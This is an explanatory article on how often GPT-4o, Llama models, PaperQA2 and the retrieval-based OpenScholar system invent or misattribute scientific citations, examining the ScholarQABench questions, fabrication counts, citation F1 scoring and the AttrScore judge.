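# How accurately OpenScholar cites scientific papers compared with GPT-4o and other commercial language models

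## The systems compared and the questions they were asked

OpenScholar is an open-source system that answers scientific questions by searching a large collection of research papers and citing what it finds. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released it in November 2024, and *Nature* published their paper about it on 4 February 2026. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, invented 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited as accurately as human experts.

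That comparison uses a different measure for each system. For GPT-4o, it is the share of cited papers that do not exist, and for OpenScholar, it is how well the cited text supports the sentences that cite it. OpenScholar could also search for papers, while GPT-4o could not. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the journal's press release, describes OpenScholar as able to outperform commercial language models. The significance of that claim depends on which commercial models the team tested and what it let them look up.

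### Citing from memory and citing from a search

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers, note that this kind of prediction is decades old and that recent models look so different mainly because they appear to do much more with it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model but does not give it a library of papers to consult. A memory-only model, which answers without searching, therefore produces a reference the same way it produces any other sentence, by putting together names, a title and a journal that plausibly belong together.

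*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, returned a correctly formatted reference to a nonexistent paper when asked for recent papers on a marketing technique. Some of the author names match one real study, the opening of the title matches another, and the journal is real. Niimi then had the model recommend five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were correct in every detail, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its bibliographic details. Above roughly 1,200 citations, it reproduced them almost word for word.

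Language models cite famous papers tolerably well from memory, but they cite new ones badly. In *GhostCite* (2026), about 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 matched no real paper, compared with about 99% of those dated to 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the training objectives lead to errors even when the training text has none, so cleaner text would not eliminate them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still found invented references in 35.3% of responses from five models released in 2026 and tested without web search.

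With retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model takes its references from a datastore, a searchable collection of text from papers, instead of from memory. A search program first finds relevant passages in the datastore, which in OpenScholar are blocks of about 250 words. The program gives the model the question and the numbered passages, and the model uses those numbers as citations in its answer. Each number leads back to a real paper. The datastore can also include papers that appeared after the model's training ended.

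The model can still attach a real passage to a sentence that the passage does not support, or write a reference from memory instead of using the passages. Asai (2024), OpenScholar's lead author, acknowledged in the project's launch post, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, that the system occasionally makes both errors.

### What each system could see

The preprint of November 2024 has the full list of contestants.

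| System | Model that writes the answer | Sources available to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's GPT-4o, version of 13 May 2024 | None (memory only) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Meta's open-weight models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters | None (memory only) |
| Plain retrieval | Each of the three models above | The top passages from OpenScholar's datastore, supplied once |
| OpenScholar-8B | Llama 3.1 8B after further training by the team | Datastore, Semantic Scholar and web search |
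| OpenScholar-70B | Llama 3.1 70B, without further training | Same as OpenScholar-8B |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Same as OpenScholar-8B |
| PaperQA2 | GPT-4o | PDF files of papers that the team could download |
| Perplexity Pro | Perplexity's paid search service | Perplexity's own search |

GPT-4o answers the questions in three setups. In the first, it works from memory. In the second, it is given retrieved passages, ten for a question that needs several papers and five for a question about one. In the third, it runs inside the full OpenScholar pipeline, which also re-sorts the passages, has the model criticize its draft and checks the citations. Because the underlying model is the same, any difference between the three results comes from the sources and the procedure. The two Llama models are tested in the same three setups, except that the 8B model inside OpenScholar has had extra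 training.

The comparison does not include GPT-4o with an ordinary web search. In the memory-only runs, the model had to answer and then list the titles of the papers it relied on, with nothing to check them against. This is a fair test of memory but a poor guide to how a chatbot performs when it looks papers up before citing them. Early on, the team tried something closer to that, a model working with Google's search data. Asai told the University of Washington that it "wasn't very good on its own" and might cite papers of little relevance, cite only one paper, or draw on a random blog post. This account is a researcher's recollection and includes no scores.

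OpenScholar's datastore holds only open-access papers, so the system mostly can't draw on work behind a publisher's paywall. The often-quoted size of 45 million papers is for a version that runs up to October 2024. The preprint's experiments used the previous version by default and added papers from the web and from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for research, with a cap of ten.

PaperQA2 is the system most comparable to OpenScholar. It is a literature tool that uses GPT-4o to rank papers, summarize them and write the answer. Its makers had not released the collection of papers it searches, so the OpenScholar team ran the public code on PDFs it downloaded, choosing papers suggested by OpenScholar's own retrieval and Semantic Scholar. PaperQA2 therefore lacked paywalled papers it might otherwise have used, and the team acknowledged that this may have lowered its performance somewhat.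 But using OpenScholar's retrieval to help choose the papers may have helped PaperQA2. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, and the scores are for this reconstruction, which may differ from the tool as its makers run it.

Perplexity Pro had no programming interface for its search product, so the team used software that operates a web browser to save its answers from the screen. The screen did not show which snippet of a source each citation was based on, so the team could not compare the snippets with the sentences that cited them. They therefore scored the content of Perplexity's answers but not its citation accuracy.

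The citation results for "commercial models" cover only GPT-4o, either alone or inside PaperQA2. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, so they don't count as commercial here, and no version of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini appears in the results. The one commercial product that did its own searching has no citation score. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the *Nature* article came out, and Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, objected that the paper compares OpenScholar only with models that were already obsolete.

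### The questions in ScholarQABench

The team built ScholarQABench, a set of questions and methods for scoring the answers, to test these systems. Its core is 2,967 new questions that experts wrote in 2024, most of them meant to require several papers to answer. The team added three older sets whose questions can each be answered from a single paper. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) mistakenly describes ScholarQABench as a second version of OpenScholar.

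| Set | Field | Items | What the experts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | Questions, with a list of points a good answer should contain |
| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | Questions only |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | Questions only |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | Questions, with full answers and citations |
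| SciFact (older) | Biomedicine | 208 | Claims to label true or false |
| PubMedQA (older) | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes-or-no questions |
| QASA (older) | Computer science | 1,375 | Detailed questions about one paper, with answers |

The biomedicine and neuroscience sets make up 93% of the new questions. Six experts with PhDs wrote them by picking papers in their own areas and imagining what the authors might have wanted to know from the earlier literature. Their instructions included an example question about the molecular mechanisms by which chronic inflammation contributes to colon cancer. A question about the result of one named clinical trial was unsuitable because a single paper could answer it. The experts did not have to check that their questions had answers, and the team did not commission any answers, to save money. These 2,759 questions can therefore be used only to measure whether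 the citations in an answer support its sentences. This matters little for comparing citation accuracy, but it means that the large number of questions does not strengthen claims about whether the answers are right.

Those claims rest mostly on the 100 computer science questions. Professors, postdocs and research scientists wrote the questions, and for each one two other experts searched the web and listed the key points of a good answer, 4.4 on average. The experts could then revise their lists after seeing answers from four AI services. The team later graded two of those services, GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, against the same lists. If seeing the answers biased the lists, it probably favored the commercial systems.

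An OpenAI model graded the answers. The key points count for 60% of the correctness score, and length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts make up the other 40%. The team observed that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score low even when the rest of the answer is good. GPT-4o's lower correctness score may therefore partly reflect its citation problem, which is also measured separately.

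ScholarQA-Multi is the only one of the new sets with complete human answers and the only one that includes physics. PhD students and researchers with doctorates, all with more than three years of experience in their field, wrote questions about recent literature and answered them with citations, without AI tools. Each answer took 56 minutes on average. One photonics question, for example, asks how to cool the center-of-mass motion of levitated nanoparticles.

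Specialist questions about recent work are difficult for a model that cites from memory, because the relevant papers appeared rarely or never in its training data. Niimi's 17 invented references in 100 came from broad topics such as diffusion models, which have many well-known papers; the median citation count in that sample was 818. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, the 78–90% for GPT-4o is a rate for specialist research questions, and it would very likely have been lower for easier ones. Researchers do ask specialist questions, so this is not a flaw in the benchmark.

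The team collected the computer science set in July 2024 and the mixed set in September 2024. It advised anyone reusing the sets to leave out papers published after those dates, because the reference material cannot cover them. The computer science set now has a successor, ScholarQA-CS2, which Ai2 includes in a newer benchmark, AstaBench, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

### The preprint and the Nature article

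The *Nature* version appeared fourteen months after the preprint, and its headline numbers are slightly different. In the preprint's abstract, OpenScholar-8B outperforms GPT-4o by 5% in correctness and PaperQA2 by 7%. The margins in the *Nature* abstract are 6.1% and 5.5%, as reproduced by Price (2026) in *Journal Article* on the library news site infoDOCKET.

This looks like a correction to the abstract rather than a new result. In the preprint's own table, OpenScholar-8B scores 51.1 on the 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6, so OpenScholar-8B leads by exactly 6.1 and 5.5 percentage points. Asai's launch post has the same two numbers. Both abstracts give the same range for GPT-4o's invented citations, 78–90%.

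Sources also differ on the size of the benchmark. Both abstracts give 2,967 questions and 208 long-form answers. The 208 matches the total of 108 full answers and 100 lists of key points, so "answers" is a slightly loose term. The University of Washington's statement gives 3,000 questions, which is evidently rounded, and 250 answers, which doesn't match either abstract.

Scores for individual systems and question sets come from the preprint, which has the detailed tables. Figures attributed below to the *Nature* version come from its abstract, Nature Asia's press release, the university's statement and the Times Higher Education report.

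## How often each system invented references

A fabricated citation refers to a paper that does not exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* distinguishes this from a citation that gives the wrong authors, year or journal for a real paper.

 

The 78–90% figure for GPT-4o covers only what that 2026 paper would call fabrication, and OpenScholar's rate by the same measure was zero. The gap comes almost entirely from how the two systems produce a reference. Other researchers who tested GPT-4o without a search tool found much lower rates.

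### How the team counted them

Asai, He and colleagues describe the test in the preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024). They checked whether a paper existed for each title that GPT-4o and the two Llama models listed after answering from memory. They counted the reference as fabricated if no paper had that title. Otherwise, they fetched the paper's abstract to test separately whether the paper supported the answer.

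Asai and colleagues don't explain how closely a title had to match or which database they searched. The notes to their scoring code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *ScholarQABench* (2024), list separate scripts for grading answers against the experts' key points, checking whether citations support their sentences, and rating the writing, but none for checking titles. Anyone repeating the test therefore has to choose a matching rule. A strict rule would count a real paper with a garbled title as fabricated, while a loose one could accept an invented title that resembles a real one. A real paper missing from the database would also count as fabricated.

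A later experiment can be used to estimate how much the rule matters. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked 176 references from GPT-4o by hand. They accepted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched its title and authors, and 35 references failed. Of the 141 that passed, 22 had a mistake in the title. A strict rule that rejected all 22 would have raised the fabrication rate from 19.9% to 32.4%. That increase is large, but far too small to account for GPT-4o's rates in the OpenScholar test.

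The title check was also lenient because the models listed only titles, so they could not be marked down for a wrong author, journal or date. Titles are also among the details models recall best. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 began to recall titles and first authors at lower citation counts than journals and volume numbers, and hardly learned publication years at all. In Linardon and colleagues' experiment, 64 of the 141 real references had at least one wrong detail, most often the DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper online. About two-thirds of those 64 had the right title and would have passed a title check.

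### What each model scored

The preprint has results for two fields. The last column below is the number of references minus the number fabricated.

| Field | System | References per answer | Fabricated per answer | Share fabricated | Real papers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | GPT-4o | 5.74 | 4.52 | 78.7% | 1.22 |
| Computer science | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.14 | 4.78 | 78.1% | 1.36 |
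| Computer science | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.20 | 4.79 | 92.1% | 0.41 |
| Computer science | OpenScholar-8B | 9.65 | 0 | 0% | 9.65 |
| Biomedicine | GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.97 | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| Biomedicine | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.98 | 6.74 | 96.6% | 0.24 |
| Biomedicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.58 | 5.46 | 97.6% | 0.12 |
| Biomedicine | OpenScholar-8B | 6.25 | 0 | 0% | 6.25 |

GPT-4o cited about one real paper per answer in computer science. In biomedicine it cited about one for every four answers, so most answers cited none. OpenScholar-8B cited roughly 8 times as many real papers in computer science and 23 times as many in biomedicine.

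GPT-4o invented references at least as often as Llama 3.1 70B. Size made a difference in computer science, where the larger Llama model invented 78.1% of its references and the smaller one 92.1%. In biomedicine, all three models invented close to 100% of their references, which left little room for a difference.

Asai and colleagues don't give the number of answers behind these averages or their margins of error. If the computer science rows cover all 100 questions in that set, GPT-4o listed about 574 titles, and 452 of them had no match. With a sample of that size, the half-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could easily be chance, while the 14-point gap between the two Llama models is probably real. Recalculating the percentages from the printed counts changes two of them, 78.1% and 97.6%, by about a quarter of a point, which is too small to matter.

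The mismatch with the abstract's headline range is larger. That range is 78–90% for GPT-4o, but the table lists GPT-4o at 78.7% and 94.8%, and no model at 90%. The preprint's results section gives a range of 78–98%, which fits the table because it covers all three memory-only models. The upper end is the result for Llama 3.1 8B in biomedicine.

Asai's launch post says GPT-4o invented more than 90% of the papers it cited on biomedical questions, which agrees with the table. It also gives a range of 80–95% for GPT-4o "and other models", but that range includes inaccurate citations as well as nonexistent ones. The *Nature* article kept both of the preprint's ranges, judging by the passages that Times Higher Education quotes from it. The headline figure of 90% may be left over from an earlier run, but neither the preprint nor the launch post explains it. The headline makes GPT-4o look slightly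 better than the detailed results do, so the figures to use are 78.7% for computer science and 94.8% for biomedicine.

The 78–90% range reported for GPT-4o is the share of its references that were invented. Nature Asia's press release says GPT-4o invented citations "around 78–90% of the time", which a reader could take to mean that 10–22% of its answers had no invented references. An average answer contained four or five invented titles, so probably close to 100% of answers had at least one.

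### Why OpenScholar's rate was zero

OpenScholar invented no references because of how it is designed. The model cites numbered passages that the search program has found, and each passage comes with the title of its paper. Software can use the number to look up the passage and create the reference, so the model never has to produce a title.

To fabricate a reference in this format, the model would have to write a number that matches no passage, such as 14 when it had received only ten. A simple program can catch that without interpreting the answer's text. In the launch post, Asai likewise described the 8B model as grounded in real papers "by construction".

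Any model that cites numbered passages this way would invent almost no references. That includes GPT-4o and the original Llama 3.1 8B, which had the worst results in the table when it worked from memory. The preprint doesn't test this directly because it has no fabrication count for plain retrieval. The *Nature* version comes closer to testing it. According to Times Higher Education, it found no invented references in either field from "either OpenScholar LLM", which apparently means both OpenScholar-GPT-4o and OpenScholar-8B. If so, GPT-4o invented no references when it cited numbered passages, though it invented most of them when it worked from memory.

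Koellinger and Ugot, in *Zero hallucinated citations*, also reported no fabricated references from SciWeave, their competing retrieval system, on 100 ScholarQABench questions, and they too credited the design. They were promoting the product, but there is little reason to doubt this result, because a system designed this way should not fabricate references.

This limits what the fabrication test can show about OpenScholar in particular. The fabrication rate would still be zero if its trained model, its reranker (which sorts passages by relevance) and its self-criticism step were all useless. The test shows that citing retrieved passages prevents the invented references that memory-only models produce, but not that OpenScholar does this better than another system with a search program and numbered passages. The useful measure for comparing such systems is whether the cited passages support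 the text.

The zero also may not cover every paper that OpenScholar mentions, since the 8B model occasionally cites one from memory. In one example from Asai's launch post, an answer cited "Si et al.," which the search had not returned. The public demo shows these citations without a link, which gives attentive readers some warning. Asai and colleagues don't say whether their count included them, and a count of numbered references would have left them out.

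A search tool alone does not give a model the same protection. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database of papers may still invent or corrupt details while processing the search results. In *GhostCite*, online search had no consistent effect on how often models produced invalid references, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found invented references from models with web access. Errors are still possible in those setups because the model can write the reference itself after reading a search result. OpenScholar's protection comes from tying each citation to a stored passage whose source is already recorded.

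### Lower rates in other tests

GPT-4o invented references far more often in the OpenScholar test than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did in most other studies. Researchers began counting invented references soon after ChatGPT appeared. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found six earlier studies covering a total of 732 references, of which 51% were fabricated. The rates ranged from 17% in a medical study to 94% in a geography study that had only 18 references.

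In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics like those American universities set for first-year students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for at least five scholarly sources in each paper. They then searched for each reference in several databases and, if they still couldn't find it, looked through the journal issue where it should have been. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors nearly matched those of an actual work.

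Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, set a narrower task. They asked the models to find randomized trials that met the criteria of 11 published reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, a group of muscles and tendons in the shoulder. They tested the July 2023 versions, so the results are older than the publication date suggests. They counted a reference as fabricated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, which could include a real paper that a reader could still find by its title. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, invented 95 of its 104 references.

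In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 references, preferably from the last ten years. They requested a general overview and a specialized review of digital treatments for each of three mental disorders.

Two larger studies asked models to suggest references for published papers from memory. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues used machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. They removed the names from the in-text citations and asked the models to suggest the missing references. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), GPT-4o suggested references for about 10,000 journal papers from 1999 to 2021. The prompt gave each paper's title,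 authors, year, journal and abstract and asked for a set number of relevant references, as shown in the slides for *LLMs Amplify Matthew Effect* (2025). The rates for both studies in the table below come from the shares of real references that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* attributes to them.

| Test | Model | Task | References checked | Share fabricated |
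|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Student papers on broad topics | 222 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Student papers on broad topics | 414 | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Trials of shoulder treatments | 139 | 39.6% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trials of shoulder treatments | 119 | 28.6% |
| Algaba and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 | Missing citations in 166 machine-learning papers | Not given | 32–36% |
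| *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* | GPT-4o | Reference lists for 10,000 papers | 274,000 | 50–60% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Mental health reviews | 176 | 19.9% |
| Asai and colleagues | GPT-4o | Specialist questions, computer science | Not given | 78.7% |
| Asai and colleagues | GPT-4o | Specialist questions, biomedicine | Not given | 94.8% |

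### Why the rates differ so much

Familiarity with the topic probably explains more of the variation in these rates than any other factor. Linardon and colleagues tested this most directly by using the same model and two prompts and changing only the disorder. GPT-4o invented 4 of 68 references on major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder. The rates for individual reviews ranged from 2.9% for the general overview of depression to 45.8% for the review of digital treatments for binge eating.

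The effect of a more specialized prompt was less clear. It raised the rate for binge eating disorder, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general overview had the higher rate, 32.3% against 23.5%. Across all three disorders, the rates were 24.3% for specialized reviews and 16.7% for general ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each combination had only one review, and references within one answer are not independent, so the 2.9% and the 45.8% could both change a good deal on a second run. However, an economics study described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 became less reliable as prompts became more specialized.

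The real papers that models cite from memory also suggest that familiarity matters. About 90% of the existing papers that GPT-4o suggested in the 10,000-paper study were among the most-cited 10% in their field, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. A model can write a decent overview of depression from famous papers, but it will probably know fewer relevant papers for many ScholarQABench questions, which experts wrote about their own research areas, such as bioimaging or neuromodulation.

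Models probably invent references more often when asked for recent papers. Asai and colleagues give the 78–90% rate for requests to cite up-to-date literature, and in *GhostCite* models invented references dated to 2025 far more often than those dated to 2000. The shoulder test avoided this problem because Chelli and colleagues asked only for trials published by 2020, and the models' training data ran to September 2021. But about two-thirds of the references suggested in Algaba and colleagues' test were real, even though the machine-learning papers they used were too new for GPT-4 to have seen. New papers cite many older ones, and the models could also use the text around each missing citation as a clue.

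The prompts also differ, but the number of references requested doesn't explain GPT-4o's high rates. Longer lists should lead to more invented references because they require less familiar papers. Yet GPT-4o invented most of the five or six titles it listed per answer in the OpenScholar test, and a fifth of the 17 to 36 it listed per review in the mental health test. The freedom that the prompt allows may matter more. A model writing a general overview can stick to points that have well-known sources, while a model answering a specialist question has to address that topic whether or not it can recall a relevant paper.

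In some tests, chatbots invented journal articles more often than books. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found similar rates, 78% for articles and 12.9% for books. The OpenScholar test asked for papers, so GPT-4o had little opportunity to cite well-known books. Publication type can't explain the low rate of invented references in the mental health test, where 94% of the references were journal articles.

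Some of the gap remains unexplained. GPT-4, an older model, invented 28.6% of its references on rotator cuff trials, a narrow medical topic, while GPT-4o invented 94.8% on the biomedical questions in ScholarQABench. The age of the papers and OpenScholar's unpublished matching rule may each account for part of the difference. None of these studies ran the same questions through two different checks, so their results don't show how much each contributes. The 94.8% is best treated as GPT-4o's rate on these questions under this title check.

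The figures also don't form a trend over time. GPT-4's 18% in 2023 and GPT-4o's 78.7% in 2024 come from tasks too different to show that OpenAI's models got worse. Comparisons between generations are most reliable within a single study, and both studies that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identical tasks found that GPT-4 invented fewer references.

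## How often the cited papers supported the text

A citation to a real paper can still mislead readers if the paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. This error is harder to catch than an invented citation, because a reader has to open the paper and look for the claim.

Asai and colleagues used citation F1, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how well each system's citations supported its text. Scoring requires only the answer and the text it cites, so they could use it on all four new question sets. GPT-4o scored below 1 on every set, and OpenScholar-8B scored between 42 and 57. PaperQA2, which also works from papers it is given, did about as well as OpenScholar-8B.

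### Recall, precision and F1

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) wrote the rules in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* for answers that cite Wikipedia and web pages. The rules treat each sentence as one statement and combine two measures.

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the passages they cite. The scorer joins all the passages a sentence cites and checks whether together they support the whole sentence. The sentence gets 1 if they do, and 0 if they don't or if it cites nothing.

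Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statement. If a sentence fails the recall check, all its citations fail too. If it passes, a citation fails only when it is irrelevant, meaning that its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. In symbols, let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P support the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A citation c from the set of citations C is irrelevant if

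$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(C \setminus c,\, s) = 1$$

The two measures are then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{statements that need a citation}} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help}}{\text{all citations}}$$

*SciAtlas* (2026), a later project that reuses ScholarQABench, writes out how they combine:

$$\text{Citation F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

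F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system can't get a high F1 by giving only one well-supported citation in a long answer, or by citing ten papers for every sentence.

If two papers each fully support a sentence, both count, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalize the redundant citations common in human writing. Both also count if each supports half of the sentence, since removing either one would leave it without full support. But if a paper supports only part of a sentence that the other citations already fully support, the automatic check counts it as irrelevant, though a human reader would probably give it some credit.

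### A worked example

Suppose an answer has three sentences and cites four real papers, A to D.

| Sentence | Papers cited | What the papers contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A supports the sentence, B adds nothing | Yes | A |
| 2 | C | C supports the sentence | Yes | C |
| 3 | D | D does not support the sentence | No | None |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations help support the text, so precision is 50%. Citation F1 is 57%. The fabrication rate is zero because all four cited papers exist.

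If D were an invented paper, the fabrication rate would rise to 25%, but F1 would still be 57 because sentence 3 had no support either way. This assumes that an invented reference still counts as a citation, which the preprint doesn't state. A system that invents no references can therefore still have a mediocre F1.

Small changes in style also affect the score. Deleting B would raise F1 from 57 to 67, although B only wasted a reader's time. Adding a fourth sentence with no citation would lower F1 from 57 to 50, even if the sentence only introduced the topic.

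That last case matters because someone has to decide which sentences need a citation. The only filter Asai and colleagues describe is dropping sentences under 50 characters, which are often headings. They apparently counted the rest. OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer about cooling levitated nanoparticles opens with two longer uncited sentences, one on why cooling matters and one on the range of techniques. Later, it calls one technique robust and easy to extend to three dimensions, also without a citation. But the sentence just before that cites two papers on the technique, and most readers would assume the papers support both sentences.

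Asai and colleagues found that citations in neighboring sentences often support an uncited sentence, and acknowledged that their scoring may therefore be "overly strict." Under the formulas above, an uncited sentence lowers recall but does not affect precision.

### The automatic judge

Checking citations by hand for thousands of answers would have been very expensive, so the team used a model called AttrScore to decide whether a passage supports a sentence. Yue, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of it in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023). The version used here is based on FLAN-T5-XL, a Google language model with about 3 billion parameters, fewer than any of the models whose answers it checked.

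AttrScore gives each pair of sentence and passage one of three labels. "Attributable" means the passage fully supports the sentence, "extrapolatory" means it has too little information to tell, and "contradictory" means it conflicts with the sentence. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, a search engine gave Germany's unemployment rate in 2020 as 4.31% but cited a page that gave 3.81%, so the right label is "contradictory". For citation F1, only "attributable" counts as support.

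Real labeled examples were too expensive to collect, so Yue and colleagues assembled about 64,000 from existing datasets for related tasks, such as fact-checking and question answering. They created some errors artificially, for instance by replacing the right name in an answer with a wrong one. They warned that these errors may be simpler than those real systems make.

Two research groups have compared AttrScore's labels with known answers. One of them, the Ohio State University group that built AttrScore, did so in two studies. The first two rows below use all three labels, and the last two use only "supported" and "not supported".

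| Test | Material | Examples | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Answers from Microsoft's New Bing search engine | 242 | 75.2% |
| Yue and colleagues | Artificial errors | About 4,000 | 55.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Answers to questions by experts in many fields | 612 | 58.0% |
| Buchmann and colleagues | Answers about scientific papers | 200 | 76% |

The 58.0% is calculated from the error rates in *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Half of the test examples had proper support and half didn't, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. AttrScore erred mostly by being too lenient. It accepted about 65% of the unsupported examples and rejected about 19% of the supported ones. It did better on the benchmark's six other collections, most of which had easier questions. Expert questions were hard for every model tested, and GPT-4 did barely better than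 AttrScore on them.

Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) ran the closest test to OpenScholar's task in *Attribute or Abstain*. They labeled 200 answers to questions about research papers and compared three automatic judges. AttrScore came last with 76%, behind TRUE with 79% and MiniCheck with 83%. The researchers used MiniCheck for their own experiments on papers.

AttrScore can't have been as lenient on ScholarQABench as it was on the expert questions. At those error rates, even an answer with one unsupported citation in every sentence would have a precision of about 65, but OpenScholar-8B's precision on the mixed set was 42.5. One possible reason is the length of the inputs. AttrScore's training examples had at most 512 tokens (word pieces), or somewhat under 400 words. A sentence that cites two of OpenScholar's 250-word passages exceeds that limit, so AttrScore may miss support that comes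 late in the text. Asai and colleagues don't say how they handled long inputs.

Even a judge that is often wrong can rank systems correctly if its mistakes average out. Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human raters and found that its decisions matched theirs 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The average scores were much closer. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's recall was 75.3 according to TRUE and 74.7 according to the raters, and a weaker model scored 50.3 and 51.6. TRUE's recall score was noticeably too high only when the team had also used TRUE to pick the best of several answers, which gave 83.9 instead of 79.3. OpenScholar doesn't use AttrScore to choose or revise its answers, so its scores shouldn't be inflated in this way.

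Asai and colleagues didn't check AttrScore this way on their own questions. Their human evaluators rated other qualities of the answers, and the team left a detailed human analysis of citation accuracy to future work. An F1 of 50 doesn't mean that half of a system's citations are wrong, because the judge may have accepted bad citations or rejected good ones, and the sentence rule lowers the score further. Differences of a few points between systems are weak evidence for the same reason, but a difference of 40 or 50 points is far too large to come from these problems alone.

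### What each system scored

The table shows citation F1 from the preprint on the four new question sets.

| System | Computer science | Mixed | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (memory only) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar-70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

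Unlike the headline comparison, this table uses the same measure for both systems, and the gap is still very large. The two Llama models, answering from memory, scored 0.0 on every set, no better than GPT-4o.

Among the systems that work from retrieved text, OpenScholar-8B has no clear lead. PaperQA2 beat it by 4.4 points on the mixed set and 5.9 on biomedicine, roughly tied it on computer science, and was 0.8 behind on neuroscience. The 4.4-point lead could be chance, since the mixed set has only 108 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation for the lead on biomedicine, which has 1,451. PaperQA2 got these scores even though the team's reconstruction of it had no access to paywalled papers. The preprint's statement that OpenScholar outperforms PaperQA2 "by a large margin" fits OpenScholar's correctness scores better than its citation scores.

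PaperQA2 also scored higher than OpenScholar-GPT-4o on all four sets, by 5.2 to 12.5 points, although both use GPT-4o to write the answer. OpenScholar's best citation scores came from the 70B version, which had no extra training. The 70B version scored higher than PaperQA2 on the mixed and neuroscience sets and lower on the other two.

The preprint gives more detail for the mixed set.

| System | Words per answer | Citations per answer | Precision | Recall |
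|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (memory only) | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 |

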